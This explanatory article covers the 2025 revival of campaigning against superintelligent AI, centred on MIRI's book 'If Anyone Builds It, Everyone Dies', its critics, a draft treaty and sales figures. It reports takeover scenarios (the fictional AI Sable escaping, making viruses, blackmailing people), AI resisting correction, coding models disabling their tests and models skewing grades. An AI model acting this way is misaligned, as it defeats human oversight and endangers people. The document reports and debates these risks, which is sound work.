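# The 2025 revival of public campaigning on extinction risk from AI

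## What did campaigning on extinction risk look like before 2025, and why had it faded?

In 2025 a loose set of nonprofits, authors and activists, most of them in the United States and Britain, campaigned in public to stop companies from building superintelligent AI. They feared that such a system could literally kill every human being. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published a bestseller, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), another American nonprofit, gathered signatures for a ban. Some protesters went on hunger strike outside AI companies' offices, while others marched or lobbied legislators. The same warning had received wide publicity in 2023, but by early 2025 it had lost most of its influence on policy, especially in Washington.

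### Superintelligence and the extinction argument

Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks. Nobody has built it, and campaigners define it slightly differently. The Future of Life Institute, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, defines it as AI that outperforms all humans at "most cognitive tasks". A related term, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually means AI that matches people across the range of mental work but doesn't necessarily far exceed them. The protest group Stop AI, however, uses AGI for any "smarter-than-human AI". The choice of term matters in a proposed ban, because a ban on AGI would take effect earlier than a ban on superintelligence.

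The argument for extinction risk starts from how developers make modern AI models. They train a model by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its behaviour line by line, and they cannot simply read its aims off the numbers afterwards. Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers intend, and no one has a method known to work on a system much more capable than its makers. If a superintelligence ended up with other goals, it would probably achieve them better with more resources and worse if people switched it off, so it would have a reason to gather power and resist correction. People might be unable to stop it, and extinction could follow without any malice, as a side effect of whatever the system was doing. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI researchers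 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, lists this danger beside geopolitical instability and misuse by malicious actors. The organisers of the book's campaign go much further. Their page for a march in Washington, *March to Stop Superintelligence*, predicts that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques", and adds, "We do not mean that as hyperbole." Many AI researchers who take the risk seriously would not go that far, and others reject one or more steps of the argument.

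### The letter and the statement of 2023

The first public wave began with an open letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). It was dated 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then the company's most capable model. The signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to cover every key developer, and governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the pause to write shared safety protocols, subject to outside audit, that would make a system "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The signatories also asked governments for many other measures, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, liability for harm and public money for safety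 research.

The Future of Life Institute's open letter called for a pause in one kind of AI training. *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published on 31 March, explained that the institute did not seek a halt to all AI research or to the use of products already on the market. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, and asked whether people should build nonhuman minds that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us". It did not centre on extinction, a word that appears nowhere in its text.

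Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among the more than 1,100 early signers of the Future of Life Institute's letter calling for a six-month pause, Fortune (2023) reported on 29 March. The institute also advertised the support of Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent AI scientists, and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. The count on the letter's page eventually reached 31,810. OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented when Fortune published, and none of them paused. Silicon Valley "did not heed" the call, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). Governments imposed no moratorium either, and the six months ran out in September 2023.

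On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war (*AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, 2023). The signers included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. The heads of the companies building the technology signed too: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Executives from Microsoft and Google also signed, "but notably not Meta", according to the announcement *Statement on AI Extinction*.

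CAIS kept its statement short on purpose. The preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), was more than twice as long and explained that people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and that the statement was meant to "open up discussion". The statement named a priority but no policy, so a chief executive could sign it and keep building AI. In a 2025 newsletter, CAIS described the statement as an attempt to establish a consensus about risk and FLI's letter as a call for a specific policy on a clear timetable. The outcome was awkward for campaigners because the companies had signed the statement but ignored the letter, the only one of the two that made a demand.

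Governments acted later that year. On 30 October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order requiring developers of the most powerful AI models to report safety-test results to the federal government, and in November Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. It is hard to say how much the two texts contributed, since the success of ChatGPT had already put AI on governments' agendas. FLI's letter did lead to a new organisation, PauseAI, which Joep Meindertsma founded in Utrecht, in the Netherlands, in May 2023 and named after the letter, according to the journalist Sharon Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

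Most people in the field did not join Meindertsma's street protests. They had traditionally preferred what UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026) calls "the insider approach", working with laboratories, research centres and think tanks on safety procedures and government policy. They were cautious about open campaigning because they wanted to be taken seriously. MIRI was an exception. Its May 2024 communications strategy announced that it now put policy and communications ahead of technical alignment research and aimed to persuade major powers to "shut down the development of frontier AI systems worldwide" (MIRI, 2024). Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

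### How the politics turned

Insiders needed governments willing to write rules, and California came close. In August 2024 its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, which covered only models above a certain cost and amount of computing. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), developers would have had to submit safety plans to the state attorney general, who could hold them liable for harm, and to keep the ability to switch off models under their direct control. Gluck (2024), in *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*, notes that the bill addressed concrete harms such as cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction. OpenAI opposed the bill.

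Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and so could give the public "a false sense of security". He also thought it too strict because it would apply stringent standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. These objections conflict, as Senator Scott Wiener's office soon pointed out. Wiener warned that companies building an extremely powerful technology now faced "no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers". Yet Newsom agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and a year later he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which obliges large developers to publish their safety frameworks.

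Policy changed more in Washington. Donald Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. It was one of 78 orders and memoranda that he cancelled together in the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The preamble covers diversity programmes, the border, inflation and climate policy, but gives no reason specific to AI. Trump gave one three days later in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), where he set out to secure America's position as the global leader in AI and demanded systems free from "ideological bias". He also had federal departments review relevant work, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*.

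Vice President JD Vance told delegates at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025 that he had come to discuss "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, according to the transcript *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025). He said the future would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". When a "massive incumbent" asks for safety regulation, he argued, politicians should ask whether the rules would serve the public or the incumbent. He did not mention the 2023 extinction statement, but his argument cast doubt on its greatest asset, the signatures of the company heads.

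Other governments were also shifting, though less sharply. The Associated Press (2025) reported that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement in Paris, but the United States did not. Richards (2025), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, welcomed the break with the earlier safety-focused summits in Britain and South Korea. He cited Britain's decision to rename its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute as a sign that others were rethinking too.

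The administration published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025, three weeks after the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have barred states from regulating AI for ten years (Engadget, *Trump's AI Action Plan targets state regulation and 'ideological bias'*). In the plan, the administration called AI "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related funding, and to review investigations that the Federal Trade Commission had opened under Biden.

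The plan is less hostile to safety research than Vance's speech would suggest. The *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), as reproduced by AGORA, conceded that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output. It proposed a federal programme on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) and methods of control, along with more government testing. The stated reason was that unpredictable systems are hard to use in defence and national security. A researcher worried about extinction could still welcome this work, though the proposals placed no limit on what a company might build.

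On 11 December 2025, after the year's main campaigns had begun, Trump again moved against state AI laws. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so he used lawsuits and funding restrictions. The White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to identify "onerous" ones, and states with such laws would lose access to part of a federal broadband fund. Trump also asked his advisers to draft a federal law that would override conflicting state laws, with exceptions for child safety, data-centre infrastructure and states' own use of AI. The named exceptions did not include laws on catastrophic risk from frontier models, although he left room to add others. His stated targets were the burden on start-ups of 50 sets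 of rules and a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, and the order does not mention extinction.

### The campaigners of 2025 and what they want

Campaigners who wanted binding limits therefore had little to gain from advising the White House privately, and several groups were already addressing the public. Their demands differ mainly in how long a halt should last. A pause is temporary and lasts for a fixed time or until developers meet certain conditions. A prohibition stays in force unless stated conditions are met, and a permanent ban has no conditions for lifting it.

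| Group | What it is | What it wants | Main methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | Research nonprofit in Berkeley, where the authors of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* work | A worldwide halt to frontier AI development, by international agreement | The book, policy proposals, persuasion of governments |
| FLI | Nonprofit behind the 2023 pause letter | A prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public buy-in | Open letters, polls, funding of other groups |
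| PauseAI | Grassroots network with local chapters; PauseAI US is a separate organisation | A pause in the development of the most dangerous frontier AI | Lawful protest and lobbying |
| Stop AI | Protest group in the San Francisco area | A permanent international ban on AGI | Non-violent civil disobedience |
| ControlAI | Campaigning nonprofit based in London | A prohibition on superintelligence | Briefing legislators and helping citizens to contact them |

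Under the agreement that Scher and colleagues propose, even MIRI, whose aim sounds the most sweeping, would preserve access to current AI applications while halting dangerous advances in capability. The groups are also connected through funding and former members. Goldman reports that FLI is PauseAI's largest single funder, and Stop AI grew out of a dispute within PauseAI. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who started Stop AI in 2024, had been involved in PauseAI and wanted to break the law through civil disobedience. Holly Elmore, who leads PauseAI US, refused and told Goldman that she "kicked them out."

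## What does "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" argue, and how well does the argument hold?

MIRI's call for a worldwide halt rests on the argument that Yudkowsky and Soares published in September 2025. Their full thesis, quoted in *IABIED Book Review*, is that everyone on Earth will die if any group builds a superintelligence with methods like today's and "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". They don't say when this would happen. They accept that a safe superintelligence is possible in principle, but think that nobody is close to knowing how to make one.

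### The argument in five steps

The forecaster Peter Wildeford set out the book's reasoning as a numbered list, and Max Harms, in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (2025), adopted it as a good account. Harms is a researcher at MIRI. A condensed version runs:

1. Developers grow AI models by training them and do not design their inner workings. They can measure how a model behaves, but they cannot specify its goals or reliably read them.
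2. Training gives a model goals that only loosely match what the developers rewarded.
3. For almost any such goal, a superintelligence would do better with more resources and without human interference. It would have a reason to remove or displace people.
4. It would win, because it would outthink anyone who tried to stop it.
5. Nobody could learn from the first failure, because nobody would survive it.

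The authors conclude that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever made it and however good their intentions.

Yudkowsky and Soares use evolution to explain the loose match between what an AI is rewarded for and the goals it acquires. Natural selection favoured whatever helped our ancestors pass on their genes, so an alien observer might have expected humans to care about their genes, eat only what nourished them and have sex only to reproduce. Humans instead acquired a taste for sweetness and a desire for sex, both of which tended to produce descendants in ancestral conditions. Once they had the technology, they invented contraception and sucralose, a sweetener with no calories.

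*IABIED Book Review* adds an experiment that is not in the book. In 2022 researchers trained an AI to collect a coin in a video game, CoinRun, by rewarding it for reaching the coin, which was always at the end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the AI still ran to the end and rarely picked it up. "Get the coin" and "get to the end" had produced identical behaviour in training, so either goal earned the same reward.

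For the third step, Yudkowsky and Soares point out that people do not make sure their houses contain a prime number of stones. People have nothing against prime numbers, but human purposes rarely call for them. A superintelligence with strange purposes would have as little reason to fill the future with flourishing people, and it could use the same matter and energy for something else.

### The extinction scenario

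Three chapters of the book tell a story in which a company called Galvanic builds an AI called Sable. Sable has a long-term memory like a person's and a new ability called parallel scaling, according to AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which accompanies a retelling of the story. One night Galvanic's engineers set Sable to think for sixteen hours. It realises that it wants new skills, and for the first time it finds a workable plan for getting around the training that should keep it inside its data centre. It escapes, develops drugs and viruses, and uses a virus to justify its takeover. It becomes vastly more intelligent and builds the tiny molecular machines described in Yudkowsky's earlier writing only after it controls the planet.

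Harms explains that Yudkowsky and Soares kept Sable from improving itself much before its victory to show that the danger does not depend on a runaway jump in intelligence. They also allow for other routes, such as one in which the company alerts the government and people are cautious for a while, until a more reckless group runs a stolen copy. AI in Context dropped the book's technical breakthroughs and made its Sable a scaled-up language model that reasons in text and runs as many separate copies.

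### The treaty

Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to stop the AI race everywhere at once. They propose making it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful GPUs of 2024 (the chips that train AI models) without international monitoring, according to *More Was Possible*, Clara Collier's review in the magazine Asterisk. Larger holdings would be legal if monitored. Harms says eight such chips cost more than $200,000.

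The book's online supplement has a fuller version, MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters call its numbers best guesses. The draft measures chips against Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, and training in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations required. Post-training means further training of an existing model.

| Activity | Amount | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|---|
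| Holding AI chips in one cluster | More than 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities, under international monitoring |
| Any training run | Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Any training run | 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Report in advance; inspectors may refuse or pause it |
| Post-training run | Above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Any training run | Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The draft's chip threshold is twice the book's. At the draft's rating of 990 trillion operations a second for each H100, sixteen of them running at full speed would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the owner of a small unmonitored cluster would struggle to train a banned model from scratch. But the same cluster could pass the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so the limits on chips and on training are not fully consistent.

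Limits on computing power would fail if researchers kept finding ways to build more capable AI with less of it. The draft would therefore have governments ban or supervise work on more efficient training methods, better AI chips and kinds of AI other than machine learning. A new International Superintelligence Agency could interview people who used to do such research, and could monitor their jobs and whereabouts. Its council could make exceptions by a two-thirds vote, such as for medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

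Enforcement would extend to countries that never signed. If a state had credible evidence that someone was trying to build a superintelligence, it would normally try sanctions or the UN Security Council first. As a last resort, it could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or destroy them by military action. MIRI doesn't expect governments to accept this soon. MIRI's *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* describes the treaty as a sketch for a world whose leaders have already "woken up" to the danger.

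MIRI has since revised the text. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues recast it as an agreement that would postpone superintelligence, potentially for decades. The version in MIRI's *Summary* (2026) has fifteen articles and the same training thresholds.

Collier writes that mainstream AI safety organisations regard such policies as impossible to implement and ruinous for the world economy. Harms replies that people could keep using the AI they already have, and would miss out on growth from future models rather than become poorer. He concedes that the share prices of Nvidia, and presumably of other technology companies, would fall.

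### Alien goals and well-behaved models

The philosopher Will MacAskill, a founder of the effective altruism movement, criticized the evolution analogy in a review on X. He argued that evolution had no aim of producing creatures that would pursue genetic fitness in unfamiliar surroundings, whereas developers do try to make models behave well in new situations. They can test a model in many environments, including ones meant to make it fail, partly inspect its internal workings, and train it not to seek power.

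Rob Bensinger of MIRI, in *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), agreed that engineers have tools evolution lacked, but objected that these tools mostly yield shallow patches. For instance, researchers painstakingly train a model to stay within its rules, and it breaks them when a user switches to Portuguese. He said the evolution analogy makes a narrower point, that the link between a training target and a mind's eventual goals is complicated by default. Both men can be right. The analogy is good evidence that training can miss its target, but it does not show how often engineers who look for such failures will overlook them.

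Collier thinks that training models on human writing may even help, because they absorb human values from it. The book gives "Sydney", the persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that tried to break up a journalist's marriage, as an example of alien behaviour, but Collier finds its jealousy all too human. She adds that developers have largely dealt with the problem, since overt hostility like Sydney's was extremely rare when she wrote, even though ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users.

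Harms disputes that current models are well aligned, citing a chatbot's "Mecha Hitler" episode, cases of AI-driven psychosis, and coding models that quietly disable the tests they are supposed to pass. Bensinger adds that a model can behave well enough to keep its customers without being aligned in the way a superintelligence would need to be.

Collier agrees that fixes for a small 2023 model may not work on a much more capable one, but she objects that the book seems to use evidence selectively. If the good behaviour of current models reveals little about superintelligence, Sydney's bad behaviour should reveal little too. Harms answers that Sydney's behaviour shows how far developers are from understanding what they make. That is a fair use of the evidence, and it supports the claim that nobody can specify a model's goals, but it doesn't show what those goals would be.

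Andrew Miller, in Changing Lanes' *Book Review*, argues that Yudkowsky and Soares never establish that a capable AI must want anything in the first place. When he reposted the review, he added some evidence against his own argument. Anthropic had asked models to grade transcripts and told them that a negative grade would mean "punishment" for the transcript's author. The models gave positive grades about 74% of the time. When a positive grade brought the punishment instead, the figure fell to 3%. This looks like a preference strong enough to distort the grading. But sparing someone a punishment is a familiar human motive, so the experiment is stronger evidence that models come to want things than that they want alien things.

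### From odd goals to extinction

MacAskill also denies that a superintelligence with the wrong goals must be deadly. Suppose it cares only about paperclips but dislikes risk, so it prefers a guaranteed amount of resources to an even chance of double or nothing. It might then accept a steady salary from humans rather than rebel and risk being switched off.

Bensinger replies that an AI's caution protects people only while rebelling is riskier for it than obeying. As the AI became more capable, a rebellion would be more likely to succeed, and obeying has its own risks, since humans might replace it with another AI. Harms conceded more than Bensinger. MacAskill persuaded Harms that he had been wrong to assume any powerful AI with imperfect goals would bring catastrophe. An AI that was close enough to accepting human correction might leave people in control even when it had the chance to take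 over. Harms still doubts that companies would build such an AI without taking far more care than they do now.

Even an AI that took control might not kill everyone. Collier reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence could and would seek to dominate the world, but less agreement that extinction would follow. The book responds to several hopes for human survival, including that people might be useful to the AI, trade with it or live as its pets. A reader of the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *More Reactions to If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* made the more practical argument that an AI that killed everyone could not keep itself running, because chips wear out and replacing them takes a global supply chain and the knowledge of tens of millions of people. This objection has force as long as robots cannot do the work, but, as the reader acknowledged, it gives no reason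 to expect that people would stay in charge.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that the AI's victory in the Sable story depends on a string of improbable events: it makes biological weapons, blackmails people, and escapes notice throughout. Mowshowitz replied that Sable tries many things at once and has backup plans. The number of tries matters a great deal. A plan with five steps, each with an even chance of working, succeeds about 3% of the time, but twenty independent plans like it would give the AI nearly an even chance that at least one worked. Real attempts would not be independent, because a failure might alert people and lead them to shut the AI down. Mowshowitz doubts people would act in time, and adds that a large chance of the AI winning is reason enough not to build it.

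Collier was more specific in a comment under Harms's article, where she said biologists had told her that the kind of engineering in the story would need many slow real-world experiments, however clever the designer. She also pointed out that much depends on how superintelligence is defined. MIRI's draft treaty defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, and Harms uses the word in a similar way, so a superintelligence would by definition be able to destroy humanity. It is an empirical question whether an AI that outclasses human experts would meet that definition, and Collier expects a wide range of AIs that surpass the experts but cannot take over the world alone.

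### One chance or several

Collier's main objection is that, if that range exists, people might spend years in it and learn from AIs that fail without killing everyone. She argues that the book's claim of a single chance makes sense only if AI leaps from harmless to unstoppable, while real progress has followed fairly predictable trends. AI has spent years between the level of a village idiot and that of Einstein, a gap Yudkowsky once expected it to cross in almost no time. Mowshowitz, who mostly sides with the book, counts those years as a major source of hope.

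Harms pointed out that the story contains no runaway self-improvement before Sable has won. Collier conceded she had put the point too strongly, but still thought Sable's overnight change was a radical break with earlier AIs. Bensinger says Yudkowsky and Soares based the change on a real jump in the performance of OpenAI's o3 model on the reasoning test ARC-AGI, and that jumps of that size happen regularly in the field. He also notes that Paul Christiano, who did much to popularise the idea of gradual progress, gave sudden takeoff a 30% chance in 2018. Christiano later said he might raise this to 50% if he lost a bet with Yudkowsky about AI and mathematics, which he did.

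The book's defenders have a better reply, which works even if AI progress is smooth. Bensinger imagines a ruler who feels safe from a coup because he gives his general only one new soldier a day. Eventually the general has enough soldiers to take power. Tests run before then show how he behaves when a coup would fail, but the ruler needs to know how he will behave when it would succeed. AI developers have the same problem, because they cannot safely give a model a real opportunity to take over the world to see whether it does.

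This shows that the last test is a new kind, but not that earlier tests are useless. MIRI's staff say that current research is relevant but insufficient. Collier wonders how they can be sure it is insufficient. If Sable's misconduct is a stronger form of what earlier models did, people who had studied those models should know something about how to contain it.

MacAskill hopes that AI itself will do much of the work of alignment. Humans would align a system somewhat below human level, use it to help align a slightly better one, and so on. Bensinger, paraphrasing a colleague at MIRI, put the progress that humans and weaker AIs would make on alignment during a race at "basically none". In his argument, an AI capable of solving alignment would probably also be capable of noticing that its own goals conflict with ours, and may already have noticed. This assumes that the two abilities arrive together,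 and Bensinger offers it as a guess. Replying beneath Bensinger's article, MacAskill asked how anyone could be so confident that all of this work would fall short, including work done by AIs and in extra time gained by other means.

### A serious risk or near-certain death

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher who once worked with both authors, recommends the book to lay readers but rejects its thesis in *I Enjoyed Most of IABIED* (2025). He is sympathetic to the claim that everyone would die if someone built a superintelligence with today's techniques in a world like today's. But he argues that the world may have changed a good deal by the time someone builds one. Powerful AIs may have been around for years, and researchers may have long experience of models that misbehave with visibly bad results. The book's thesis requires that none of these differences would change the outcome, and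 Shlegeris finds almost nothing in the book to support that.

Most of these critics accept that the risk is serious. Collier says she would agree with a book about an "unacceptably high chance" that everyone might die. MacAskill gives 1% to 40% as an example of a high but not extreme risk of AI takeover, and has estimated the risk himself at 1% to 10%. The blogger Scott Alexander recommended the book to general readers, though Collier notes that he was much less certain of its main premise. Mowshowitz also thinks the authors are overconfident, and Harms says he and some colleagues at MIRI are more optimistic than Yudkowsky.

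A serious risk requires only that training can fail to give an AI the intended goals, that an AI with the wrong goals might gain by taking control, and that it might succeed. The case for this is strong, and none of the objections defeats it. The near-certainty in the book's title is much harder to justify, because doubts about the five premises compound. Someone who gave each premise a 95% chance of being true, and treated them as independent, would get a 77% chance that all five are true. At 80% each, the result is 33%. The premises are not in fact independent, so these figures are only a rough guide, but they show that near-certainty requires very little doubt about any premise.

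The argument depends mostly on the premises that training almost always produces fatal goals and that nothing people learn before the decisive test will be enough to correct them. The second premise also depends on a low opinion of the people involved. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, cites an ostensible April Fools' post from 2022 in which Yudkowsky wrote that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment "or even try very hard". Bensinger likewise calls the field "radically unserious". They may be right about the companies, but this is a forecast of human conduct, and people could prove it wrong by trying harder.

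The case for the treaty doesn't require extinction to be nearly certain. Scher and colleagues ask how governments should respond even if the chance were "only" 10%. But the case depends on the claim that nothing milder would work, which is the most disputed point. Yudkowsky and Soares expect smaller measures to achieve very little, while Shlegeris thinks incremental measures are more promising and MacAskill wants to try many at once. MacAskill's proposals still overlap with those of Yudkowsky and Soares, since he favours government monitoring of computing power and wants society to have the option of slowing AI development later.

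## How did the book become a bestseller, and whom did it reach?

MIRI meant the book to persuade politicians and ordinary readers that governments must stop the race to superintelligence. After a long drive for advance orders, it entered the *New York Times* bestseller lists in its first week and was off the hardcover list a week later. The authors' interviews reached a much larger audience than the printed book did. Former security officials, scientists and entertainers recommended it, but there is far less evidence that it changed anyone's mind.

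### From research to public warning

MIRI worked mainly on technical alignment research from 2000 until about 2022 (MIRI, 2025). For some years it kept its research private by default because it feared helping others build a superintelligence sooner. A MIRI employee commenting on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* said that an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing, but still thought it had been the right bet.

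MIRI put communications ahead of research in 2024 because it thought only international coordination could stop the race, which would require both leaders and voters to take the danger seriously. By the end of 2025, its communications team had about seven full-time staff, including Yudkowsky and Soares. A separate governance team drafted the treaty and briefed policymakers.

MIRI has not published how much it spent on the book. It expected to spend about $7.1 million on all its work in 2025, which was within its usual range. It said the costs of producing and promoting the book had "far exceeded any income". The authors had warned before publication that they would probably never "see a dime" from it.

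The new strategy also risked driving away MIRI's funders, but it did not. MIRI had not run a fundraiser since 2019 and did not know how many of its old supporters would pay for public campaigning. By the end of December 2025 it had raised about $3.4 million of its $6 million target, including a $1.6 million matching grant. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) nevertheless calls this the strongest fundraising result in its history, and adds that later gifts helped to roughly triple its reserves.

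### The drive for advance orders

MIRI announced the book in May 2025. In *Eliezer and I wrote a book*, Soares described it as a concise work of about 60,000 words for a broad audience, and said it would be professionally published, unlike much of his and Yudkowsky's earlier writing. Little, Brown published it in the United States on 16 September, and the British edition followed two days later.

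The early announcement mattered because bestseller lists count advance orders together with first-week sales, as MIRI reminded its supporters in *"If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies" release day!* (2025). Four months of orders could therefore all count toward a single week. In its July newsletter, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI offered early buyers two private online events, including a conversation between Soares and the popular blogger Tim Urban. It also invited supporters with design skills to compete to make the book's advertisements.

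Much of this campaign targeted people who already knew MIRI. One MIRI employee, writing in a personal capacity, posted *Consider preordering If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on a forum for effective altruists, a movement that has long taken extinction risk seriously. The employee conceded that some people found Yudkowsky's other writing off-putting or arrogant, but said the book was more measured. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, encouraged supporters to buy extra copies for friends but advised against buying them purely to inflate sales figures.

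On publication day MIRI asked supporters to review the book online, make videos about it and consider buying a few copies as Christmas gifts. It also offered to help reading groups, possibly by providing copies. By then MIRI had been preparing for 18 months and had a professional publicist.

### What the endorsers endorsed

MIRI sent advance copies of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to well-known people outside AI safety, and many supplied a quotation for the publisher to print. The book's website displays some of the quotations. The endorsers agreed that people should read the book, but not all of them accepted its thesis.

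| Endorser | Background | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Jon Wolfsthal | Former senior director for arms control at the White House National Security Council | Found it compelling that superhuman AI would almost certainly annihilate humanity; wants governments to act |
| Fiona Hill | Former senior director at the National Security Council | Called the analysis chilling and the book a plea to step back from self-annihilation |
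| Jack Shanahan | Retired three-star general, first director of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center | Sceptical that AI is on course to cause extinction, but thinks the proposals deserve serious consideration |
| Suzanne Spaulding | Former under secretary at the Department of Homeland Security | Thinks the issue demands attention, whether or not readers agree with the predictions |
| Ben Bernanke | Nobel-winning economist, former chair of the Federal Reserve | Recommended it as a clear and compelling account of the risks |
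| George Church | Harvard geneticist | Praised its insights into how to stop superhuman AI from killing everyone |
| Bruce Schneier | Computer security expert | Called it sober and readable, and wants sceptics and believers alike to understand the arguments |

The British actor and writer Stephen Fry endorsed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on the website of its British publisher, Penguin, saying he wants to take the book to every political and corporate leader and "stand over them until they've read it". The actors Mark Ruffalo and Whoopi Goldberg and the musician Grimes also backed it, as did Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, and the centre-left commentator Matt Yglesias, who disagree on most other issues.

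These names are a poor guide to expert opinion, because MIRI chose whom to approach and people who disliked the book had no reason to send a quotation. They are better evidence of how respectable the subject had become. In 2023, signers of the extinction statement endorsed one mild sentence. Two years later, a former Federal Reserve chair and several former White House officials were willing to be quoted on a book whose title predicts that everyone will die.

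### Rankings and sales

The book ranked eighth on the *New York Times* hardcover nonfiction list of 5 October 2025, according to The Bestseller Observatory's *Hardcover Nonfiction* (2025). It ranked seventh on the newspaper's combined print and e-book nonfiction list, according to the post *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. Both lists covered the week ending 20 September, when the book had been on sale in America for five days.

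A week later the book had dropped off the fifteen-place hardcover list in LibraryAware's *New York Times Hardcover Nonfiction Bestsellers* (2025), and it was still absent on 19 October. Quick exits are common. At least eight titles were new to the list of 5 October, and five of them were gone the following week, including a memoir by the former senator Joe Manchin. But Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation*, a warning about what smartphones do to children, had been on the list for 78 weeks by 5 October, when it was one place above Yudkowsky and Soares's book.

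The trade magazine Publishers Weekly ranks books by Circana BookScan's sales figures, drawn from bookshops, wholesalers and distributors across the United States (Publishers Weekly, 2025). The book did slightly worse on this list, entering in thirteenth place (Publishers Weekly, *Hardcover Bestsellers*, 2025).

No total sales figure is public, but the magazine's data give a rough upper limit for the first two weeks. In the week when Yudkowsky and Soares ranked thirteenth, David McCullough's *History Matters* ranked ninth. It had sold at most 9,217 copies by the end of that week, based on subtracting its second-week sales from its running total in Publishers Weekly's *Hardcover Frontlist Nonfiction* (2025), so *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* must have sold fewer. In its second week, Yudkowsky and Soares's book missed the top 25, where the last title sold 3,694. It therefore sold fewer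 than 13,000 hardcovers in two weeks through the outlets that BookScan counts. E-books, audiobooks, the British edition and later sales, including any Christmas rush, would add to this.

A book can become a bestseller by selling a few thousand copies in a week. Paul Kingsnorth's *Against the Machine*, another attack on modern technology, came eleventh on the *New York Times* hardcover list of 12 October. BookScan had counted 4,181 sales for it that week. Kamala Harris's campaign memoir, which came first, sold 170,124.

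A high place on such a list shows that a book sold quickly in one week compared with its rivals, but not who bought it, how many people finished it or whether it changed anyone's mind. MIRI had spent months asking people who largely shared its concerns to order early, so the ranking partly measures how well it organised its own supporters. One reader of *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list* noticed that the book had few Amazon reviews and asked what its ranking meant. Another replied that bookshops take notice of the list, so a good first week would help the book find readers later. A publisher can also keep using the label indefinitely. The Apple Books description of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* opens with "INSTANT NEW YORK TIMES BESTSELLER".

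### Interviews and reviews

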